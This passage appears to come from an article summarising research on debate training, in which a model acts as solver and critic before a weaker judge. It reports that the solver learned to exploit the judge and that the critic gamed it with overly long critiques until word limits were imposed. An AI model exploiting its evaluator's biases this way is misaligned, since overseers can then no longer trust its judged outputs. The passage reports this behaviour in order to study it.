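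Adding a critic made this much less of a problem. The researchers simultaneously trained the same model to act as the critic, whose role was to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, and it held up through many further training steps. When the judge was even weaker, the model learned to exploit it faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

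However, the critic also exploited the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favored long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless developers restrict the debaters in some way. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A word limit can reduce this help, because a critic that has found a subtle mistake may not have room to explain it.
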